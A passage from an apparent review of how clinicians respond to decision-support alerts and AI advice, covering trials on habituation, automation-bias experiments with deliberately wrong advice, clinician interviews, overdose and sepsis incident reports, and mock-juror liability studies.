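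It is also not known how many of the 195 clinicians who fully followed a red alert did so because of it. The earlier Penda study ran the software silently for the comparison group, but this trial switched it off, so there is no record of what clinicians without the tool did in visits that would have produced a red alert. Without that record, the calculation from the kidney-injury trial can't be repeated here.

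### Why trials rarely measure habituation

A silent-alert trial could measure habituation better than the studies that follow clinicians over time, because the silent group would reveal changes in patients or in usual care. Researchers would compare the gap between the groups early and late in the trial. They would also need to check which group had changed, as in this invented example:

| | Treated, alert shown | Treated, alert silent | Gap |
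|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Sixth month, if clinicians respond less | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| Sixth month, if clinicians have learned from the alert | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

The alert's effect shrinks by the same amount in both cases, but only the first could be habituation, because in the second clinicians now treat more patients without needing the alert.

A trial needs far more patients to detect a change in an alert's effect over time than to detect the effect itself. With about 1,200 patients, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 52%. It would need about 19,000 to have the same chance of detecting that the effect had halved from 8 points to 4 midway through, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care.

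In many trials, each clinician also sees too few alerts to study the effect of repetition. The 71 clinicians in the suicide-risk trial received 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. The kidney-injury alert fired more often, an average of 62 times per clinician over 21 months, but about half of those firings were silent. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that this alert's effect on death, dialysis and worsening injury changed over time. But the alert had no overall effect on these outcomes, so there was little to fade. Monthly figures for fluid orders or urine tests would have been more informative.

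The AI Consult trial lasted less than three months. Its clinicians had about 90 enrolled patients each, enough for some repetition, but Agweyu and colleagues give only one overall figure for how often the clinicians followed red alerts.

Trials seldom record what else was competing for clinicians' attention. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials, 96 of which tested alerts. Only 14 of those 96 measured alert fatigue, and only six of the 106 mentioned whether the hospital or clinic used other decision support. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether clinicians had tired of the alert being tested or were overloaded by all the others. Only seven trials reported results by type of user.

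Trials can also end before the support that accompanies an alert is withdrawn. The review cites a diabetes tool that clinicians largely stopped using within a year after the incentives to use it ended. The earlier Penda study ended while managers were still coaching clinicians on their red alerts, so it could not show whether the improvement would have lasted without the coaching.

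## Simulations and experiments with deliberately wrong advice

An override in a hospital log is hard to judge, partly because the right answer is often uncertain. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers, such as a drug order they know is dangerous or a warning they know is false. They can then tell a justified override from a mistake, and sound agreement from automation bias, which is accepting advice without checking it. Clinicians in these studies dismissed some correct warnings and followed some wrong ones. The older studies tested rule-based alerts and software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. The newer ones tested AI advice that participants were shown as part of the task or chose to look up, which may affect them differently from an alert that interrupts their work.

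### Residents' explanations of their overrides

In *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs and colleagues invited residents (doctors training in a specialty) at a Rotterdam teaching hospital to what they described as a usability test of the prescribing software. The analysis covers 18 residents, 12 from internal medicine and six from surgery. Each entered 36 drug orders for six invented patients, in a noisy room and under time pressure. The orders could trigger 13 rule-based alerts, of which seven were safe to override and six called for a change to the order. Afterwards, the residents explained how they had handled each alert.

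The residents overrode 75% of the 204 alerts that appeared, although only about half should have been overridden. The researchers judged 30% of responses incorrect, counting the residents' reasons as well as their actions. The action was wrong in 24% of responses. In the other 6%, residents did the right thing for a wrong reason, which a log would record as a correct response.

Inattention explained few of the errors. In eight of the 63 incorrect responses, the resident had missed the alert or couldn't say why they acted as they did. In 40, the resident had applied a rule of thumb that was wrong or didn't fit the patient, and in 15 they had thought the problem through and still got it wrong. These figures may understate inattention, because people can invent a reason afterwards and the researchers chose the more deliberate category when in doubt.

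The alert that residents most often mishandled warned that adding captopril to furosemide, another blood pressure drug, could cause a severe drop in blood pressure. Fifteen of the 18 residents failed to lower the captopril dose. The hospital's software showed this alert whichever drug came first, but the danger arises only when captopril is the new drug, which is rare. The residents' habit of overriding the alert was therefore usually sound, but it led them to make an error when captopril was the drug being added.

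Another error came from the design of the alert window. Ordering the painkiller diclofenac triggered two alerts, and when a resident overrode the first, the second appeared in the same place. Three residents did not notice the second alert and overrode it by accident. By contrast, all 18 residents dealt correctly with a thousandfold overdose of digoxin, caused by writing milligrams instead of micrograms. Fifteen of them corrected the dose before any alert appeared, so the log would not show that they had caught the error.

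### Reading alerts on ward rounds and after hours

The Rotterdam residents worked alone, but on a ward round the doctor who sees an alert is often not the one who chose the drug. Baysari and colleagues shadowed 46 doctors in 14 specialist teams for *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing* (2011). Senior doctors chose the drugs and junior doctors entered most of the orders. The juniors nearly always ignored the alerts and never mentioned them to the rest of the team. Of 96 drug orders, 48% triggered at least one alert, and doctors read only 17% of the alerts, according to *JAMIA*, HealthExec's news report on the study.

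In *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support*, Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues (2013) followed 12 junior doctors at a Sydney teaching hospital in the evenings. The doctors read 78% of 113 alerts. Wang and colleagues describe the 17% on ward rounds and the 78% in the evenings as a contrast between senior and junior doctors. But junior doctors also received most of the alerts on the ward rounds, so the setting is a more likely explanation. Bell and colleagues also found that prescribers overrode alerts more often on ward rounds than at other times.

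The evening doctors read about 88 alerts but changed an order after only six, so they read at least 82 and left the order as it was. Jaensch and colleagues suggest that many of the alerts were irrelevant. Neither study had cases with known answers, so they can't show how many of the unread alerts mattered. But they do show that doctors can read most of their alerts and still override around 95% of them.

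### Correct prompts dismissed on mammograms

Radiologists were using computer prompts long before current AI. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and the radiologist decides whether each mark matters. Researchers can test these decisions with old images from patients whose later health is known.

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) used mammograms from 300 examinations, 66 of which showed a cancer that had been missed at screening. Eight radiologists graded each case, looked at the software's marks and graded it again. They dismissed about 70% of the marks that correctly pointed to a cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, which reported an early presentation of the results. They were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible in two views but the software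 had marked it in only one. The inconsistency may have seemed a reasonable sign of a false alarm.

Less experienced radiologists dismissed fewer correct marks and gained more from the software, according to Health Imaging's *AJR*. It also quotes the researchers' estimate that a radiologist might need to read several thousand mammograms before finding the software useful. To see roughly why, suppose that five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the radiologist misses one of the five, and the software marks half of the missed cancers. That gives one useful mark in 2,000 examinations. If the radiologist recognises only a third of these marks, the software helps once in 6,000 examinations. Meanwhile, the radiologist sees thousands of false marks and has good reason to conclude that the software is unreliable.

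Software prompts can also lead radiologists to accept false alarms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancer was found between screenings. The software put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free cases. With the software, radiologists identified cancer in 42% of readings where it was present, up from 32%. But they also recalled women for more tests in 24% of readings where there was no cancer, up from 17%, and all 19 recalled more women overall. In total, the marks led to 58 more correct detections and 118 more unnecessary recalls.

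The software in Nishikawa and colleagues' study was state of the art in 2003, so the 70% figure doesn't show how radiologists respond to current AI.

### False and missing alerts in a prescribing test

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, deliberately included wrong rule-based alerts. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients, each of whose drug lists included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave a correct alert about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed that drug and gave a false alert about a safe one, so half of the alerts students saw were false. For the remaining three, there was no checking.

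The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert. The students still often followed the false alerts.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alert | False alert, real danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
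| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the software gave false alerts, the share of scenarios in which students left out a safe drug rose by 57 percentage points. When it gave no alert for a dangerous drug, students missed the drug 29 percentage points more often than when they knew that nothing was checking their work. In Meyer's terms, the first effect is misplaced compliance and the second is misplaced reliance. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference to either effect.

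The students accepted about 92% of the correct alerts and 64% of the false ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But the acceptance rate in a log of this experiment would be about 78%, and 42% of those acceptances would be mistakes. Final-year students know less about drugs than practising doctors, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing, so experienced prescribers might do better.

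### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI and its errors. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult prepared recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and gave the other half unaltered recommendations.

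Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6). If these scores average all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the effect on those three would be about twice as large.

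About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and the freedom to decide whether to consult it therefore didn't protect them. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Physicians who ask for advice may also be more willing to accept it than those interrupted by an alert.

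*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested accuracy cues as a remedy in a follow-up trial. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy score from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

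The cues may have prompted physicians to examine doubtful advice more carefully, or physicians may simply have trusted the lights. If they simply trusted the lights, they were relying on another kind of automated advice and would be no better protected when a light was wrong. Showing some physicians a deliberately wrong light would distinguish between these explanations.

### When the AI withholds its prediction

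Software can hide doubtful advice instead of labelling it, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (sudden, severe breathing problems) and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

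Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored how likely each condition was, and the researchers chose three of these six cases to include at least one potentially harmful score. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and also hid a few correct ones because a real system would make some mistakes. The results below cover only decisions where the AI's score was wrong or hidden, and similar decisions made without AI.

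| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians seem to have taken the model's abstention as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they first had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The scores still on display may instead have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Either way, the missing scores influenced their decisions, much as missing alerts influenced the students in Lyell and colleagues' study.

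Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with the software may explain the difference, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with the cases seen without AI, but did not report a test of the five-point difference in accuracy between the two AI groups. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors. But tiredness would affect both groups, so it can't easily explain why only one gave more unnecessary treatment.

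### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

To study how clinicians reach decisions, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four sepsis cases taken from real hospital stays. The clinicians worked on the first case without AI. For the other three, a model recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

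From the recordings, they identified four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took up part of the advice, such as one drug, a dose or the timing |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of the advice or none, depending on the patient |
| Trust | 2 | Let the advice influence every decision |

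Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. Most of the apparent agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, as with the silent alerts in randomised trials. The nine-point difference could be due to chance, since the group without AI included only 24 decisions. Adding an explanation made clinicians rate the advice as more useful but did not noticeably change how often they followed it.

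The recordings also reveal effects that a log would not show. One clinician in the "ignore" group gave fluids as planned, but said the advice "made me question more than I would've". Another agreed with starting a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids for a couple of hours first. A log would probably count both as overrides. Partial agreement also occurs outside the laboratory, and was the most common response to red alerts in the AI Consult trial.

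Nobody knows the best treatment for these four patients, so the study can't show who was right to ignore the AI. Clinicians often rejected its advice after considering it, because they wanted information the model lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or how ill the patient looked.

### Dismissal and over-acceptance in the same person

The Rotterdam simulation shows that the same clinician can wrongly dismiss one alert and wrongly follow another. One alert correctly flagged an overdose of valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that the patient was taking for nerve pain, but the maximum dose it suggested, 600 mg three times a day, was still too high for nerve pain. Five residents followed that suggestion. Fifteen of the 18 residents had mishandled the captopril alert, so at least two of the five must have made both mistakes in a single session (15 + 5 − 18 = 2).

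The residents' knowledge of the drugs may explain the difference. They knew captopril and furosemide as a standard combination and had a ready rule for dismissing the warning. Few knew the right dose of valproic acid, so they had little basis for questioning the number on the screen. One of Sivaraman and colleagues' "consider" clinicians similarly rejected a vasopressor dose that seemed clearly wrong but went along with the AI on a case they felt ambivalent about. Deferring to advice on unfamiliar questions is often sensible, but those are also the questions on which clinicians are least able to recognise wrong advice.

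Acceptance alone does not show whether a clinician intended to check the advice. Of the five residents who followed the wrong valproic acid dose, three said they would check it later with a specialist or a textbook. Of the six who followed a correct dose recommendation for hydroxychloroquine, another unfamiliar drug, four said they would check, a similar proportion.

### Whether repetition changes the response

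None of these experiments with deliberately wrong advice varied how many alerts people saw. Lyell and colleagues' students saw six alerts each, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had six cases with AI. In the Singapore hospital study, the average doctor received about 57 catheter alerts.

The closest evidence comes from *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*. Six people read chest X-rays in four batches with software that marked possible lung nodules. They dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%), 16 in the first two batches and 16 in the last two. They accepted ten false marks in the first two batches and six in the last two, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers showed no sign of tiring of the software or growing too trusting of it, but the numbers are small, and the study did not compare readers who had seen many marks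 with others who had seen few.

Researchers could test the effect of repetition directly by randomly assigning clinicians to see 5, 50 or 200 AI alerts of the same accuracy, then showing everyone one correct and one wrong alert. Clinicians who saw the most alerts should reject both more often if repetition leads to dismissal, or accept both more often if it leads to uncritical acceptance. If clinicians learn to judge the alerts, they should get better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

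### Differences from real clinical work

In most of these experiments, half of the alerts or cases contained wrong advice, which is an unusual error rate. Most sepsis alerts are false, while reviewers of the AI Consult trial considered only 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians check less when advice is usually right, as Manzey and colleagues' students did, they might follow a larger share of an accurate system's errors than these experiments suggest. The one available comparison does not show this difference, since clinicians in the AI Consult trial at least partly followed 25 of the 42 bad recommendations (60%) and Lyell and colleagues' students followed 64% of false alerts.

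The software's effect also depends on how common the disease is. About a quarter of the cases in the study of 19 radiologists had cancer. If the software changed the radiologists' decisions by the same amount among 2,000 women, ten of whom had cancer, it would lead to about 140 more unnecessary recalls and one more detected cancer.

The sessions were also short, and no patient could be harmed. Jabbour and colleagues' survey took about 20 minutes, and Sivaraman and colleagues' sessions lasted 20 to 50. Participants may have checked less than they would for a real patient, or more, because they had fewer distractions and knew that researchers would look at their answers. In Rotterdam, 15 of the 18 residents said the observer had not influenced them, but three said they would have consulted a textbook with more time. The test software could not accept orders for tests, so the Rotterdam researchers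 counted a stated plan to monitor the patient as correct handling where monitoring was appropriate, although some of those tests would not have been done on a real ward.

Most of these conditions were the same for participants who got correct advice and those who got wrong advice. They are therefore more likely to distort the percentages, such as the 64% of false alerts that students followed, than the finding that wrong advice causes more mistakes.

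## What clinicians say, and what incident reports add

Logs and trials record what clinicians did about an alert but rarely why. Interviews can supply the reasons. Some doctors said they had thought about alerts that they closed at once, and some nurses described responding to alerts they didn't trust because hospital policy required it. However, clinicians may misjudge their own attention. Incident reports describe harms too rare to show up in most studies. Neither interviews nor incident reports can show how common a reason or a harm is, because only a few clinicians give interviews and most incidents become public only if they ended badly or nearly did.

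### From not noticing to clicking through

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. As far as the researchers knew, all the alerts the doctors received were rule-based. The researchers sorted the doctors' accounts using a psychological model that divides how people process information into four stages.

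In the first stage, noticing, doctors mostly missed passive alerts, but also some interruptive ones. One said of warnings about expiring prescriptions, "my eyes will gloss over it". In the second stage, recognising, doctors identified an alert by its title, colour or layout and read little else. One described the process as "it's an ECG one, cancel" (an ECG is a heart tracing).

At the third stage, understanding, doctors stopped working out what an alert meant for the patient and relied on what they remembered about that kind of alert. One had read a drug alert properly the first time, but later thought, "I just know that this is not relevant to me". At the fourth stage, acting, doctors had come to dismiss alerts automatically, which one described as "like whack-a-mole".

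In the interviews, doctors gave examples of most of the explanations for ignored alerts. One said that colour makes no difference once an alert has appeared 20 times in a day, which sounds like habituation. Another spoke of a "boy who cried wolf" effect, and a third said that fatigue "comes in waves" when work builds up, which fits cognitive overload. Doctors complained about alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, but they rarely blamed the total number of alerts.

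Some doctors became more attentive after making a mistake, but the effect wore off. One said that when nothing had gone wrong for a long time, "your brain kind of becomes complacent again". This could be habituation returning after an interruption, or the doctor's sense of danger may have faded.

### Fast dismissals that involved thought

Some alerts that doctors dismissed quickly were still useful, because they prompted a moment's thought and took little effort to process. For example, an alert might remind a doctor of a risk they had already dealt with. A log would record only that the doctor overrode the alert and did so quickly.

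Many doctors who recognised alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued by them and considered this an efficient way to work. The alerts that doctors consistently found tiring were the ones that were hard to interpret, and some doctors eventually began dismissing these quickly to avoid the effort. A long dwell time can therefore mean that a doctor is reading carefully or that the alert is confusing. A doctor who has stopped reading alerts may also report no fatigue.

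Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as measuring their responses. But they did not observe the doctors or examine their alert logs, so they could not check whether the doctors who trusted themselves to recognize alerts quickly were right to do so. One doctor said that allergy and interaction alerts looked alike and took longer to tell apart, which suggests that a glance is not always enough. The three Rotterdam residents who overrode a second alert without noticing it could not have described that mistake in an interview unless someone had pointed it out.

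The override reasons in the log can be guesses too. One Australian doctor said nobody had explained how to respond to the alerts, so "you just choose something that makes sense". Others said having to give a reason made them at least skim important alerts. Doctors also judged an alert's importance by how easily they could close it. One asked, "if it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?"

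AI alerts could change these habits in either direction. Newton and colleagues suggest that complex or constantly changing information would take more effort to interpret, while alerts that were usually right might lead doctors to accept them automatically. Automatic acceptance seems a greater risk with tools such as AI Consult than with sepsis alerts, most of which are false.

### What the first users of AI Consult reported

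Penda Health introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, so it did not produce alerts, but its use can still be compared with what clinicians said about it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined records of 258,106 visits with interviews and group discussions involving 42 staff, mostly clinical officers. Use of the tool rose from 4% of visits in February 2024 to 47% by the start of October.

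Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, though clinicians may have been more likely to rate advice they liked. The ratings also do not measure whether the advice influenced what clinicians did. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians using this version often did not act on correct advice.

The interviews were more mixed. Fourteen people said the advice was accurate most of the time, but some had seen the tool recommend drugs that were not available in Kenya. Four had seen it misidentify a medicine, in one case mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

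Seven staff recalled being sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them. They and others said confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. That is a plausible explanation for the rise in use, but the researchers did not compare clinics that received different amounts of support.

Clinicians also did not always use what they valued. Some praised the longest type of response for learning and for complex cases, but the share of AI Consult visits in which clinicians used only this type fell from 16% in February to 9% in September. The share of visits in which they used only the short summary fell from 60% in February to 35% in April, then rose to 58% by September. Clinicians may value detailed explanations but seldom have time to read them.

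Six staff said they used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfident clinicians were not asking for help they needed, a problem that the automatic second version was meant to solve. But the researchers did not check whether clinicians made more mistakes in visits without the tool, so some clinicians may have been right that they didn't need it.

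### The overdose in San Francisco

Doctors can also learn from colleagues to ignore alerts. In the Australian interviews, new doctors asked colleagues how to respond, and watched them click through alerts and complain about the inconvenience. Some felt unspoken pressure to work fast. Junior doctors also overrode alerts about drugs that someone senior had chosen, because "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it". This may help explain why the junior doctors Baysari and colleagues shadowed on ward rounds nearly always ignored alerts.

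Such advice contributed to an overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 2013. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare immune condition, was in hospital for a colonoscopy and was due to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra. He received 38½ (other accounts round this to 39), according to *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a review of a book that traces the error from the order to the patient. He had a seizure but recovered.

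The rule-based safety system had warned about the dose. PSNet attributes the overdose largely to colleagues having told the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". If so, the override does not necessarily reflect the doctor's own experience of repeated alerts. A doctor who follows such advice may dismiss an alert the first time it appears, before habituation or habit can develop.

GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that Brooke Levitt, the nurse who gave the tablets, thought the dose seemed high. She had worked at the hospital for ten months. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, then scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the patient was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

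The scanner could compare the tablets with the order but could not detect that the order was wrong. The overdose therefore involved both a dismissed warning and misplaced trust in a computer's confirmation. Robert Wachter, the UCSF doctor who wrote the book, said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that staff had been waiting for a digital system to fix this kind of error, but in this case it was "acting partly as the perpetrator".

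In other incident reports, an overridden dose alert was one failure among several. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient whose home medication list gave a digoxin dose of 0.0625 without a unit. When the patient moved to a rehabilitation facility, staff there ordered 625 micrograms instead of about 62. A pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and did not call the prescriber, although the facility's policy required it. The patient received ten times the intended dose and later died.

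In PSNet's *Finding fault default alert*, a resident unfamiliar with the ordering software overrode an alert about phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, and prescribed 500 mg three times a day. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert as well, and a community pharmacy did not question the dose. The patient suffered temporary harm, and the hospital changed the software's default from three doses a day to one.

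All three reports show how an overridden alert can be part of a series of errors that harms a patient. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody writes up the many overrides that cause no harm. Fewer or better-designed alerts might not have prevented the harm in any of the three cases. The pharmacist in the digoxin case, for example, might have overridden the alert even if it had been the only one that day.

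### Sepsis alerts as a reason to call for help

Staff in English hospitals described sepsis alerts as prompts to look more closely at a patient. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, interviewed 13 nurses and nine consultants (senior doctors) in three hospital groups and observed staff at two of the groups. All the alerts were rule-based.

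An emergency consultant said that after an alert, they would check the patient's vital signs to see what had triggered it and whether it matched the patient's condition. Less experienced staff could use an alert to justify asking for help. One nurse said that alerts helped junior colleagues do this "because they cannot ignore it". An alert can therefore change a patient's care even if the nurse learns nothing new from it, because it makes it easier to call a doctor about a patient who already looked unwell.

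No junior doctors took part in this study, partly because they were on strike, so the claim that they cannot ignore alerts comes from other people. Junior doctors in Australia said they often ignored alerts, but they were mostly describing alerts about drugs and routine care.

The three hospital groups had different problems. One used a passive icon for patients deteriorating from any cause. Staff there found it easy to use, but some thought colleagues relied on it too much and referred patients unnecessarily. At another, several people complained of alert fatigue. One nurse worried that junior staff could become "so fixated on the number" that they neglected basic nursing skills. Others said staff on some wards assumed their patients would never get sepsis. Staffing, training and the availability of an emergency outreach team also differed between the hospitals, so the alert design can't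 account for all the differences in what staff reported.

*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), a US study based on interviews with 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, also describes staff who had already considered sepsis. One clinician said that after following a patient for a couple of days and settling on a treatment plan, they would choose "no suspected sepsis" and move on. The same clinician had often pressed the button "just to get it off the screen" while trying to do something else. The recorded answer might therefore reflect a decision from the day before, or no decision at all, even though it looks like a fresh judgement about the patient.

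### The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids

Following a sepsis alert can be dangerous even if the patient has sepsis. *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026) describes an incident a few years earlier at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system produced a sepsis alert. Under the hospital's protocol, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

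Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were not working properly, so extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart objected to the treatment, not to the idea that the patient might have sepsis. Recording only whether she received fluids, or only whether someone assessed her, would not have shown that the protocol was unsuitable for her. The first record could have made his refusal look like a failure to respond to the alert, and the second could have counted the case as an acceptance.

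The story relies on Hart's account. The hospital declined to comment on the case but said it uses AI to support its staff's judgement, not to replace it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI incidents, relies on the same article and lists the alert's developer as unknown. It uses the article's publication date as the incident date because the real date is unknown. Neither source reports whether the patient had sepsis, and it is uncertain whether the fluids would have harmed her.

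Both nurses had doubts, but Levitt followed the computer and Hart refused to do what the alert had prompted. Hart had worked at his hospital for years, compared with Levitt's ten months, and he could see a specific reason not to give the treatment. Either difference could have made it easier for him to object, but two cases aren't enough to tell which one mattered.

### Reasons to comply without believing an alert

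Hospital rules can require staff to respond to an alert whatever they think of it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. If staff followed the policy, the logged response rate would be near 100%, even though Mitchell says his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts. Kaiser said its monitoring tools support clinicians, who make the decisions.

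UC Davis Health in California tried out BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said she often followed up vague alerts without finding anything useful. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

Supervisors can add to the pressure, as the charge nurse did in Nevada, and performance targets can too. Hospitals in England audit whether patients with suspected sepsis get antibiotics within an hour, which gives staff a reason to act quickly on an alert even if they doubt it. Penda's ranking of clinicians by how many visits they left in red may have had a similar effect.

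Using recorded times to measure responses was also a problem in the English audits. A consultant told Lazzarino and colleagues about a patient whose notes showed that antibiotics had already been given. The software recorded a prescription at 13:30 and a dose at 13:31, about an hour after that note. The consultant inferred that staff had treated the patient promptly and completed the paperwork afterwards. An auditor using the later times could wrongly conclude that staff had missed the target.

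Fear of legal blame can make clinicians take an alert seriously. One Australian doctor was grateful for alerts about medicines for patients going home because a mistake could be disastrous and "it is on you legally". The same fear can also keep unhelpful alerts in use. According to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they could be held liable if a patient was harmed without a warning.

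### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for missing something that an AI system found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had found the abnormality, and in others the AI had missed it too.

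AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the percentages of participants who considered the radiologist liable:

| Missed condition | AI found it | AI also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the AI's answer alone raised the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with an AI finding they don't believe. But the experiment measured jurors' opinions and did not test whether radiologists change their decisions to avoid being sued. It also covered only missed abnormalities, so it does not show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy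 patient for a harmful test.

The share of participants who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the abnormalities the AI flagged were false alarms. Sepsis alerts are false even more often, so publishing their error rates might help protect clinicians who override them, although the experiment didn't include a sepsis case.

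The same research team later tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI also affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the follow-up used the same hypothetical case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

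Both experiments used written cases, and participants did not hear evidence or deliberate as a real jury would. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up may not predict real outcomes, and that it is unknown whether a second review would reduce blame when the AI had missed the abnormality. If real jurors responded this way, radiologists would have a legal reason to look at flagged scans twice, even if the second look never changed a diagnosis. The extra time would look like closer attention to the AI's advice, although some of it might serve only to protect against a lawsuit.

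## What an override or a followed alert can and cannot prove

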